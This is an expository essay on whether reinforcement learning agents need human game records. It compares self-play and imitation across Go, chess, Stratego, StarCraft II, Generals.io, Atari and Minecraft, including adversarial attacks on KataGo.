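AlphaGo Zero's more famous result is even weaker evidence about human data. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, by 100 games to none, but AlphaGo Lee used an older network design. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Using a residual network, whose layers have shortcuts around them that make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead is expected to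 win about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could have produced a score like 100–0.

There is also reason to doubt that starting from human games limits a program's eventual strength much here. Once self-play begins, every training target comes from the program's own searches and results, and AlphaGo Zero trained only on its most recent 500,000 games. In a program like this, the human games would influence later training only through the starting weights. They could still do harm if they gave the program habits that self-play never corrects, but AlphaGo Master's record doesn't establish that this happened.

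Silver and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning takes only a few more hours than training on expert data and produces a much stronger player. Their experiments support this well if the alternative is imitation. The experiments also establish that Go programs don't need human games, but they leave open whether training on human games followed by self-play would have produced a stronger or weaker player than AlphaGo Zero.

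AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence, territory and which groups of stones live or die. It found common corner sequences from professional play and later favored variations that professionals had not known. Ladders, in which one side chases a fleeing stone by repeatedly threatening to capture it, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

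AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a game lasts 200 moves, then at 0.4 seconds a move this comes to more than 12 years of continuous play, which DeepMind spread over many machines. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Human games reduced the amount of practice AlphaGo needed, but when a simulator is available, developers can get more practice by paying for more computing.

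### Chess, shogi and Atari

AlphaZero applied nearly the same settings to Go, chess and shogi. None of the programs in this table trained on human games.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
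| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |

In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training. Its training times were short because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, which suggests that the network was very good at picking out which positions to examine.

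Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match's fixed minute per move and to memory settings that he thought far too small for the number of processor threads. DeepMind reported a longer match in *Science* in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. The dispute was always about the margin of victory. Whatever the margin, a program with no human games had reached the level of the best engines, which their makers had refined with expert knowledge for decades.

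The same method can be used to train players for different games, but as Plaat points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so each game needed a new network trained from random weights.

MuZero took away another support by learning the model that its search relies on. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide its network into three functions. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f does what AlphaZero's network does, giving move probabilities and a value, but from the hidden state instead of the board:

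$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

To train it, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played and feeds the actual actions through g for five steps. At each step, the predicted move probabilities should match those of the search, the predicted value should match the eventual result, and the predicted reward should match the real one. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for these three predictions. It does not have to resemble a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

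With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it used a smaller network. The model also held up in longer searches than those used in training. MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet its play in Go kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, as did that of a program that had the real rules.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. On the standard scale, random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median across the games was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2, the previous best. MuZero beat R2D2, which learns without a model or search, in 42 of the 57 games. A version of MuZero that re-searched its old games with the latest network still had a median of 731% when limited to 200 million frames of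 experience per game. Despite these averages, MuZero scored almost nothing in a few games.

Looking ahead helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. The gains in Atari levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its policy alone.

### Learning Go without search

All of these programs search while they train, and AlphaGo Zero's loop depends on the search to produce better moves than the network's own. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, asked whether a program could learn Go without that help. Their program, QZero, has one network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected result of playing move a in position s. It then chooses moves with high estimates more often. After each move it adjusts the estimate towards

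$$r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right]$$

where s′ is the position that the opponent now faces. The minus sign in front of the sum reflects that whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. The term with α keeps the play varied. No tree appears in this formula, only the next position, and the program can reuse old games many times.

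QZero also has a cold-start problem, because its training targets are mostly its own estimates, which are meaningless at first. In three attempts to train on these targets alone, the network ended up giving the same output for every input. Liu and Wang then added an initial "ignition" stage, in which the network learned directly from the reward, meaning who had won each game, and all three further attempts worked.

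The program trained for five months on seven ordinary graphics cards and was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it. It reached 5 dan on an online platform, which they equate with an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100.

The claim that QZero performs about as well as AlphaGo is based on comparing their networks without any search during play, which gives AlphaGo a rating of about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network reaches 3,055 without search, and top professionals are rated roughly 3,600 to 3,800. The ratings come from different pools of players, so the comparison is rough, but QZero is much weaker than the program that beat Lee Sedol. It is good evidence that a program can reach a strong amateur level of Go on modest hardware, without human games or search during training. Whether the same approach would reach superhuman strength with more computing power is unknown.

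### Why games with one winner suit self-play

Programs can learn Go and chess without human games partly because both are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. In such a game, every equilibrium gives the same result, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that result against any opponent.

The argument is short. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The first player wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. In the first equilibrium, the first player cannot gain by switching from x to x′, so u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y). In the second equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by switching from y′ to y, so u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y). Putting these together,

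$$u(x', y') \le u(x', y) \le u(x, y)$$

The same reasoning with the equilibria swapped gives u(x, y) ≤ u(x′, y′), so the two results are equal. This number is called the value of the game. The second player cannot push the result below it by leaving the equilibrium, so a player who uses x gets at least the value against any opponent.

A program that reaches an equilibrium by playing itself therefore doesn't need information about how people play. Which equilibrium it finds doesn't matter, even if its opponent learned a different one. This isn't true in games with several incompatible equilibria, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

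The guarantee is only that the program won't lose on average. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. Someone who had watched that opponent could win every round by playing paper. So although a program doesn't need human records to avoid losing to people on average, they could help it beat people by as much as possible, by showing what mistakes people make.

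The theorem does not show how to find an equilibrium. In chess and Go, both players see everything, so every position has a best move that a search can look for. When players hide information from each other, good play often has to be random, and simple self-play may cycle through strategies without settling on an equilibrium.

### Stratego

Stratego hides a great deal of information from its players. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the board, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. A player can choose from more than 10³³ arrangements, whereas a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. The value of a move depends on what the opponent believes about the player's pieces, and those beliefs depend on how the player would have played with other arrangements. For example, a bluff works only if the player would sometimes make the same move with a strong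 piece.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play and became strong but did not reach the level of the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a program that reached that level without human games.

Their program, Ataraxos, starts from random weights and plays itself. One network sets up the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the results of the same games. The main difficulty is keeping the strategies from cycling, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalise departures from random play and limit how far each update can change the strategy. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink together during training. When the penalty shrank too fast, the program improved quickly but soon became predictable, which left it little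 room to learn more and often made it easy to exploit. For moves, the penalty is a KL divergence from a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Developers elsewhere use the same kind of penalty to keep a system close to human behaviour.

When Ataraxos plays a match, it also searches. A third network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible arrangements from these predictions, plays each candidate move forward from them using its own policy for both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. It then updates its policy once more, as it did in training, but only for the current decision, and draws its move from the result. This took about 1.3 seconds a move, faster than people play.

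Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. That is a very large margin in Stratego, where strong players must take risks and often lose games to weaker ones. The conditions favoured Niemeijer. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's online archive of the games, notes that he knew the program would not adapt to him and that he could look for its weaknesses from one game to the next. He also earned extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, the program then won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

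The main training run took a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and comprised 163 million games. Training the network that predicts hidden pieces took another four days on four of the chips. The total cost was a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues put the computing cost at about a 500th of DeepNash's and the number of games at about a 30th. Much of the saving came from a simulator that runs millions of moves a second. The program needed fewer games because it had a better learning rule, though one might have expected such a reduction to require human data.

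The same approach beat three of the four top-ranked human players at Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. It also set records in the Chinese card game dou dizhu and in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where its partners were other AI players.

Nobody appears to have trained a comparable Stratego program on human games first, so Stratego lacks the matched comparison that Go has. The Stratego result still weakens the idea that self-play works only in games where nothing is hidden from the players.

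### Opponents that beat superhuman programs

The guarantee of a minimum result holds only for exact equilibrium strategies. A trained program only approximates one, and it learns most about positions that its own games tend to reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo in positions its own games rarely reach. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play guided by search, as AlphaZero does, with some techniques specific to Go.

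Researchers froze KataGo and trained an opponent solely to beat it. In ordinary self-play, the search looks for moves that work against good replies. This opponent's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so it could find lines that are weak Go but that KataGo handles badly.

The resulting program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. Its main method is to let KataGo encircle a small group of its stones, and then to surround the ring of KataGo stones. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses every stone in it. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player without computer help during the games.

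AlphaZero's record against Stockfish and Ataraxos's against Niemeijer show that these programs beat very strong opponents who play sensibly, but not that they are unbeatable. Niemeijer had 20 games in which to find a weakness in Ataraxos's play, while a trained adversary can practise for as long as its designers like against a program that no longer learns.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each time they trained a new adversary against the defended program:

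- The version of KataGo that had practised on positions from the attack lost 91% of its games to the new adversary.
- They also alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. A further adversary still won 81% of the time.
- Suspecting the type of network, which looks for local patterns on the board, they trained a Go program with a different type called a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games.

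Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but none withstood a new one, and most of the reliable new attacks used variations of the same ring. In principle, enough training against enough adversaries should bring a program closer to an equilibrium, but nine rounds were evidently not enough, even in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice.

Human games would probably not have helped much, because people rarely build rings like this against each other and the records contain few examples to learn from. AlphaGo started from human games and still had blind spots. In the one game it lost to Lee Sedol, he played a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and the program then misjudged the position for several moves. People's advantage here is that they can use an explanation. A Go player who has heard about the trick can count how many free points the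 ring has left and start defending in time, whereas KataGo needed a great many new training games and still lost to the next version of the trick.

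## Tasks where random play almost never earns a reward

Karpathy's doubts about pure reinforcement learning concern tasks where the reward comes only after a long run of correct actions. If success takes n particular actions in a row and the agent picks randomly from k actions at each step, it needs kⁿ attempts on average to earn its first reward. With ten possible actions and six steps, that is a million attempts, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. An agent can instead start with a prior, a tendency to act sensibly. If the prior gives each correct action a probability of one half, the average falls from a million attempts to 2⁶ = 64.

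Imitating people is one way to get a prior, but there are alternatives. If the designer rewards every correct action, the agent can learn them one at a time, so six actions at about ten attempts each take about 60 attempts. Starting the agent one step from the goal, then two steps away once it has learned the last one, and so on, takes about the same number. Bundling actions together shortens the sequence. If three bundles can replace the six actions, and there are ten bundles to choose from, the agent needs a thousand attempts. Faster computers help little, because ten thousand times as many attempts lets the agent handle only four more steps. All of these methods except faster computers need a designer who understands something about the task, but none needs a recording of anyone doing it.

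Real tasks are often easier than the formula predicts, because many different sequences succeed and an agent can recover from some mistakes. But a real prior can be worse than the one in the example. If it gives five of the six actions a probability of one half but the sixth only one in a thousand, the agent needs 32,000 attempts on average.

### AlphaStar's three uses of human games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and produce armies in real time, without seeing most of what their opponent does. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Each step offers about 10²⁶ possible choices, counting every combination of order, unit and target. The basic reward is a win or a loss at the end.

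To produce a unit called a Roach in StarCraft II, a player needs 75 minerals, 25 gas, a larva and a building called a Roach Warren, which a drone has to build first. In *TStarBots*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) count thousands of such dependencies. People read about them in a tutorial, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover them through wins and losses. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, introduced a research interface for the game in *StarCraft II* (2017). They reported that their baseline agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent in a full game.

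AlphaStar used human games to overcome the scarcity of rewards in random play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways the team used 971,000 replays, all by players in about the top fifth of the rankings.

The network first learned to predict the players' actions. This training alone placed it above 84% of human players on the official game server. Reinforcement learning then started from the resulting weights.

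Human play continued to influence the agent throughout reinforcement learning, because the training objective penalized the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the imitator's.

Vinyals and colleagues also used the replays to give the agent plans to follow. For each training game, they could draw a human player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a tally of what existed over the whole game. The agent earned extra reward for sticking to this plan. For build orders, the reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's list and the human's, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Each type of bonus applied only a quarter of the time, and in the official matches the agents chose their own strategies.

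The penalty and the build orders address a separate problem from the cold start, which is that the agent abandons strategies before it learns to play them well. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. The reward then pushes it back to ground units, even if a skilled player could win more games with aircraft. To discover this by chance, the agent would have to play a precise sequence over thousands of steps. A bonus for copying someone who built aircraft keeps the agent trying them long enough to learn.

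The agents trained in a league of almost 900 players, made up of current agents and frozen copies of earlier versions. Three main agents trained to beat every other player, and nine others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. The league started only with agents trained to imitate human play, according to the announcement by Google DeepMind (2019). Training periodically reset some exploiters to the imitator's weights, which kept adding opponents based on human play. After 44 days, the main agents played anonymously on the official server and rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

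### What happened when the human data was removed

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar that used less of the human data. To save computing, they used one map and one match-up, Protoss (one of the game's three races) against Protoss. They left out the exploiters and stopped reinforcement learning after 10¹⁰ steps.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
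| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing is rated 0, the game's "very easy" opponent 418, and its "elite" opponent 603. The agent trained for ten billion steps without human data was therefore weaker than the "very easy" opponent.

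The order of these ratings is more trustworthy than the gaps between them, because the preprint's rating formula appears to use e where the usual Elo formula uses 10. If so, a 400-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to one instead of ten to one, and the very easy bot would beat the agent trained without human data in about 66% of games instead of 82%.

Starting from human play helped enormously, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the score from imitation alone. Adding the KL penalty raised the score by another 380. So in this experiment, most of the improvement over imitation depended on continually pulling the agent back towards human play. The problem with the aircraft explains this, but a prior that only helped the agent get its first few wins would not.

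The rating of 149 is good evidence that this algorithm needed human data at this budget. It falls far short of proving that StarCraft II cannot be learned from scratch, though people often cite it as proof. At the 50,000 steps a second that Vinyals and colleagues report for each agent, the ablation's 10¹⁰ steps take a little over two days, and the full 44-day run gave each agent about 19 times as much training. An agent that is still below the very easy bot after two days might stay there, or it might start improving quickly in the second week. The ablation also removed the human games without adding a substitute, such as easier starting positions or rewards for progress. The opponents used to measure the ratings came from training that began with imitation, so the ratings may be inaccurate for an agent with a very different style.

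### StarCraft II with fewer replays, or none

Nobody appears to have published a StarCraft II agent trained from scratch on AlphaStar's scale. The later projects that reached a high level all started from replays, though one of them needed far fewer. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) compared imitators trained on 4,638 and 105,034 replays with the same batch size, the number of examples in each update. Both peaked at slightly above 70% wins against the elite bot. The larger collection helped only with larger batches. Training on about 17,000 games by higher-rated players raised the win rate to around 85%. After reinforcement learning, the final agent beat two top professionals 2–0 each, with roughly a tenth of AlphaStar's computing. If a few thousand games are enough to train a useful imitator, the prior that StarCraft II requires is fairly easy to obtain, at least for a game that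 many people already play online.

Keeping the agents' strategies varied was harder. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar with much less computing power. They had 309,571 replays and an imitator that beat the elite bot 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning kept making their agent stronger, but within five days the league had settled on a narrow range of strategies. They then trained six more imitators, each on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, and added hand-written rules for a few critical situations. The resulting agent beat two players ranked in the Master league 5–0 and 4–1, although neither specialised in the race they played against.

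Another approach is to hand-code what an agent would otherwise learn from replays. A year before AlphaStar's paper, Sun and colleagues built TStarBot1, which learned without replays but chose among 165 hand-written "macro actions". For example, the action for building a spawning pool moves the camera to the base, selects a worker and places the building in a legal spot. The macro actions also included the game's dependencies, so the agent did not have to discover what a Roach requires. TStarBot1 learned from scratch in a day or two on a single GPU. Playing one race on one map, it beat all ten levels of built-in opponent, including three that cheat. Players on a StarCraft forum estimated that the hardest level was about as good as a human in the top 30 to 50%.

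Macro actions reduce both n and k in the formula, but they also limit what the agent can do. TStarBot1 could not learn good places to put buildings, because its designers had decided that location hardly mattered and chose it at random. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) extracted their macro actions from expert games instead. They trained their agent against opponents of increasing difficulty, and it won over 93% of games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

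Without such help, even small StarCraft II tasks remain difficult on modest hardware. *Two-Bridge* (2026) uses a reduced version of the game in which an agent must weigh fighting against reaching a destination. Agents trained from scratch for ten million steps, with no demonstrations or curriculum, did poorly in most variants. They made clearer progress when the destination was close, as expected, since random play is more likely to reach it. Ten million steps is only a thousandth of the budget in AlphaStar's ablation, so the study tests what reinforcement learning can do with little compute.

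Language models have recently provided an unusual kind of prior. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding models a description of StarCraft II, a raw interface and an empty file. Each model ran experiments in the game and wrote a program that then played without further help from the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at the elite level, and the resulting programs won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 test games. Against the hardest cheating opponent, three more programs won 16, 5 and 12 games. The models used no replays, but they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which probably included plenty about StarCraft. The programs played only built-in opponents, which are far weaker than the people AlphaStar played.

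### Generals.io

Generals.io is a much simpler strategy game than StarCraft II, with several thousand active players. Unlike StarCraft II, it has both a strong agent trained with human games and an even stronger one trained without them. Two players each start with a base called a general on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and whoever captures the opponent's general wins. Armies grow over time, faster for a player who holds more land or captures neutral castles. Players see only the cells they own and those next to them.

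Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, began with 347,000 replays and kept the 16,320 that were short and recent enough and included at least one strong player. After three hours of learning to predict the moves, their network could beat mediocre players, but its style was narrow and easy to exploit. Self-play made it stronger but also led it to put nearly everything into attacking, which experienced players could defend against.

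Straka and Schmid dealt with this by shaping the reward in the safe way described earlier. They added to it the change in a score Φ that measured the agent's lead in land, army and castles. The shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one, and training against a pool of past versions improved it further. The final agent reached the top 25 on the public leaderboard but won only about 10% of its games against the top five.

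A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent without any human games.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random weights |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss |
| Opponent in self-play | Pool of recent versions | Its current self |
| Distance between the generals in training | Normal for the game | Short at first, then wider in stages |
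| Reinforcement learning | 36 hours on one GPU | Seven days on four GPUs |
| Best human opposition | About 10% wins against the top five | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

The new agent came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the leaderboard and won 82.5% of its rated games. It beat the 2025 agent 22–1, and the one loss was due to a dropped connection. The 189–67 record is overwhelming evidence of greater strength, but the 32–18 record is weaker evidence because a player of equal strength would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

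To win this game, a player has to march a large enough army to a base it cannot see, at least 17 steps away, and random moves mostly shuffle units back and forth. Straka and colleagues write that training at this distance "is not effective", because a random policy so rarely captures the other general. So they began training with the generals only two to six steps apart, where even clumsy play sometimes ends in a capture. Once the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random, they increased the distance to 4–8 steps, then 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28.

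This curriculum replaced the human games that the earlier agent had learned from. A policy that has learned to capture a general six steps away is a decent starting point for learning to capture one eight steps away, just as a policy trained to imitate humans is a decent starting point for learning the whole game. The agent produced its own starting point at each distance, and people contributed only the idea that a nearby general is easier to capture. The curriculum requires a simulator in which designers can place the pieces anywhere, which rules it out for many tasks outside games.

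Straka instead credits a faster simulator. In his account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, he argues that imitation and shaping had both made up for a slow simulator, which ran about 3,500 steps a second. The new one runs entirely on a GPU and reached tens of millions. He writes that it generated experience so quickly that there was no need to start from human games.

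The simulator's speed certainly matters after the first win. The final agent trained on roughly 40 billion turns, or over 500 times as many samples as the 2025 agent had, counting both players. But by the arithmetic at the start of this section, in a task with ten choices per step, 500 times as many attempts would let random play reach a reward fewer than three steps further away. It seems more likely that the curriculum produced the first wins and the fast simulator produced the superhuman play. Neither account of the project includes a full-speed run without the curriculum, which would settle the matter.

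With that much experience, the reward could stay sparse too. In a smaller experiment, agents with a shaped reward led those without it by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but only about 90 after 48. The final agent was trained without shaping and still avoided the reckless style its predecessor had been stuck in. It also learned to guess where the hidden enemy base was. Straka and colleagues found a part of the network that focuses on a likely location. Between first contact with the enemy and the discovery of the base, that part focused on or right next to the correct block of cells 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing.

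Comparing the two agents does not isolate the effect of human data, because the newer one also had a different network and about 19 times as many GPU-hours. Adding the replays might help it learn faster or end up stronger, but nobody has published that test. Still, the result shows that an agent can start learning a strategy game with hidden information and a reward only at the end without human examples, contrary to one reading of AlphaStar.

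It is an open question whether the same method would work in StarCraft II. Generals.io has a smaller set of moves, a few thousand at most, and far fewer are legal at any moment. More importantly, moving the bases closer together would not teach a StarCraft agent the game's dependencies. A curriculum might have to start the agent with an army already built, then with only the buildings, then with less and less. That seems possible, but designing it would take much more knowledge of the game.

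### Montezuma's Revenge

A weak opponent can make a game easier, but Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, has no opponent. The player explores an underground temple, and to earn the first points has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross to another ladder, avoid a rolling skull and climb up to a key. Almost any mistake along the way is fatal. MuZero succeeded in other Atari games but scored zero in this one, while the human tester scored about 4,750.

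In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI showed that one human playthrough was enough for an agent to learn the game despite its rare rewards. They recorded a playthrough that scored 71,500 points, saved the game's state at many moments in it, and started the agent near the end. The agent practised from there with ordinary reinforcement learning until it regularly did as well as the human had. They then moved the starting point back a little and repeated the process until the agent could play from the beginning. It reached 74,500 points, partly by collecting more diamonds than the human and partly by making a key reappear through an apparent bug.

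The human demonstrator supplied only starting positions, and the agent never learned to predict the demonstrator's actions. This method closely resembles the curriculum in Generals.io. A map generator could produce positions near the goal by itself in that game, but in Montezuma's Revenge somebody has to reach the later rooms before an agent can start in them.

Rewarding an agent for novelty encourages it to explore before it has scored any points. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights, and gave the agent a bonus wherever the prediction was poor. As rooms become familiar, the predictions become accurate and the bonus disappears. Without demonstrations, their agent scored better than the average human at Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally finished the first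 level. Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind program that also uses novelty bonuses, beat the standard human score in all 57 Atari games.

Novelty bonuses run out. An agent may explore half of one corridor, wander off to another, and earn no bonus when it returns to the first. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues designed *Go-Explore* (2019) to prevent this by remembering every promising place. The program shrinks each screen to an image of 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one place. It keeps an archive of these places and the best way it has found to reach each one. It then repeatedly picks a place from the archive, goes back to it, takes random actions from there, and adds any new places to the archive.

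Because the agent returns to a point it has already reached before exploring further, the number of attempts it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. If it has already found the first five of six correct actions, it can return to that point and find the sixth in about ten attempts, instead of needing a million to find all six again. The agent wastes some attempts on dead ends, but the attempts needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

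The loop finds a successful sequence of actions, but the sequence would fail if anything in the game changed slightly. So Go-Explore has a second phase, which uses the sequence as its own demonstration and trains an agent on it with Salimans and Chen's method. The agent practises from near the end of the sequence, then from progressively earlier points, with some randomness added. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best result without demonstrations.

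The 2019 version returned to a place by reloading a saved state of the game, which a robot in a kitchen can't do. In *First return, then explore* (2021), the same group also trained a version that travels back to a chosen place by playing. None of this used recordings of human play, but the most famous scores depend on human knowledge of the game. When the designers replaced the tiny images with facts they knew mattered, such as the character's position, the room and the keys collected, the average score rose to over 650,000. The best run reached nearly 18 million, well above the human record of about 1.2 million.

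### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft puts players in a randomly generated world made of blocks, so memorising a route is no use. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, turn it into planks and sticks, build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, find iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player many minutes and thousands of key presses or mouse movements.

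OpenAI approached the problem using the huge amount of Minecraft video online, but this footage doesn't show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the action taken between one frame and the next. This is fairly easy because the network can also look at later frames, which show the action's effect. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the players from the labelled video.

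Reinforcement learning started from this imitator, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which is harder still because it requires diamonds. The agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. As with AlphaStar, the designers penalised the KL divergence from the imitator, and the agent did considerably worse without this penalty.

The matched experiment used the same rewards but random starting weights. That agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is the first step. Trees are everywhere and each log earns a reward, but breaking a log by hand takes three seconds of holding down the attack button with the cursor on the log. VPT's agent acts 20 times a second, so it has to choose to attack 60 times in a row. If it attacks with probability one half each time, it will manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or a billion billion.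 An agent trained on human play has already learned to hold the button down.

DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft without watching people play. It learns a model of the game from its own experience and improves its policy by practising inside that model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that every one of their training runs found diamonds. Each run used one GPU for nine days, while VPT's imitation stage used 720 GPUs, also for nine days.

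The two projects set different tasks, however. DreamerV3's reward was similar to VPT's, with one point for each of twelve milestones from the first log to the diamond. But DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, while VPT's agent had to open a menu and drag items with the mouse. Blocks also broke much faster in DreamerV3's version of the game, because an agent that samples its actions at random rarely repeats one for long enough to break a block. This change removed the obstacle that had probably stopped VPT's agent from learning to collect logs.

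Hafner and colleagues tested other algorithms under the same conditions. Several older methods, also starting from random weights, got as far as the iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond, but only DreamerV3 found diamonds. This suggests that the milestones and simpler controls brought most of the task within reach of ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the better algorithm accounted for the last step. No one has published a trial of VPT's agent with random weights under DreamerV3's conditions, or of DreamerV3 under VPT's, so we can't tell which approach is better by comparing VPT's 2.5% with the diamonds DreamerV3 found from scratch.

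For the version with mouse and keyboard, Hafner went back to human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which he wrote with Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to reach diamonds using about 2,500 hours of contractors' recorded play. It practiced only inside a model trained on those recordings and first played the real game when it was tested.

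## Playing and speaking with people

In StarCraft II and Minecraft, human records helped agents reach their first rewards, and a good curriculum can sometimes do that job instead. It is less clear what could replace human records when the reward depends on other people's habits, as it does for two drivers who must keep to the same side of the road. Both drivers receive the same reward:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
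|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

In self-play, one policy drives both cars. If it keeps right with probability p, its expected reward and the slope of that reward are

$$J(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = 4p - 2$$

The slope is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so a network whose random starting weights put p at 0.51 will learn to keep right every time, and one that starts at 0.49 will learn to keep left. Both end up with a perfect score in training, but the one that keeps left scores zero in France. It lacks only one bit of information, which is the side other people drive on. More self-play won't help it, because at p = 0 any drift to the right lowers the reward.

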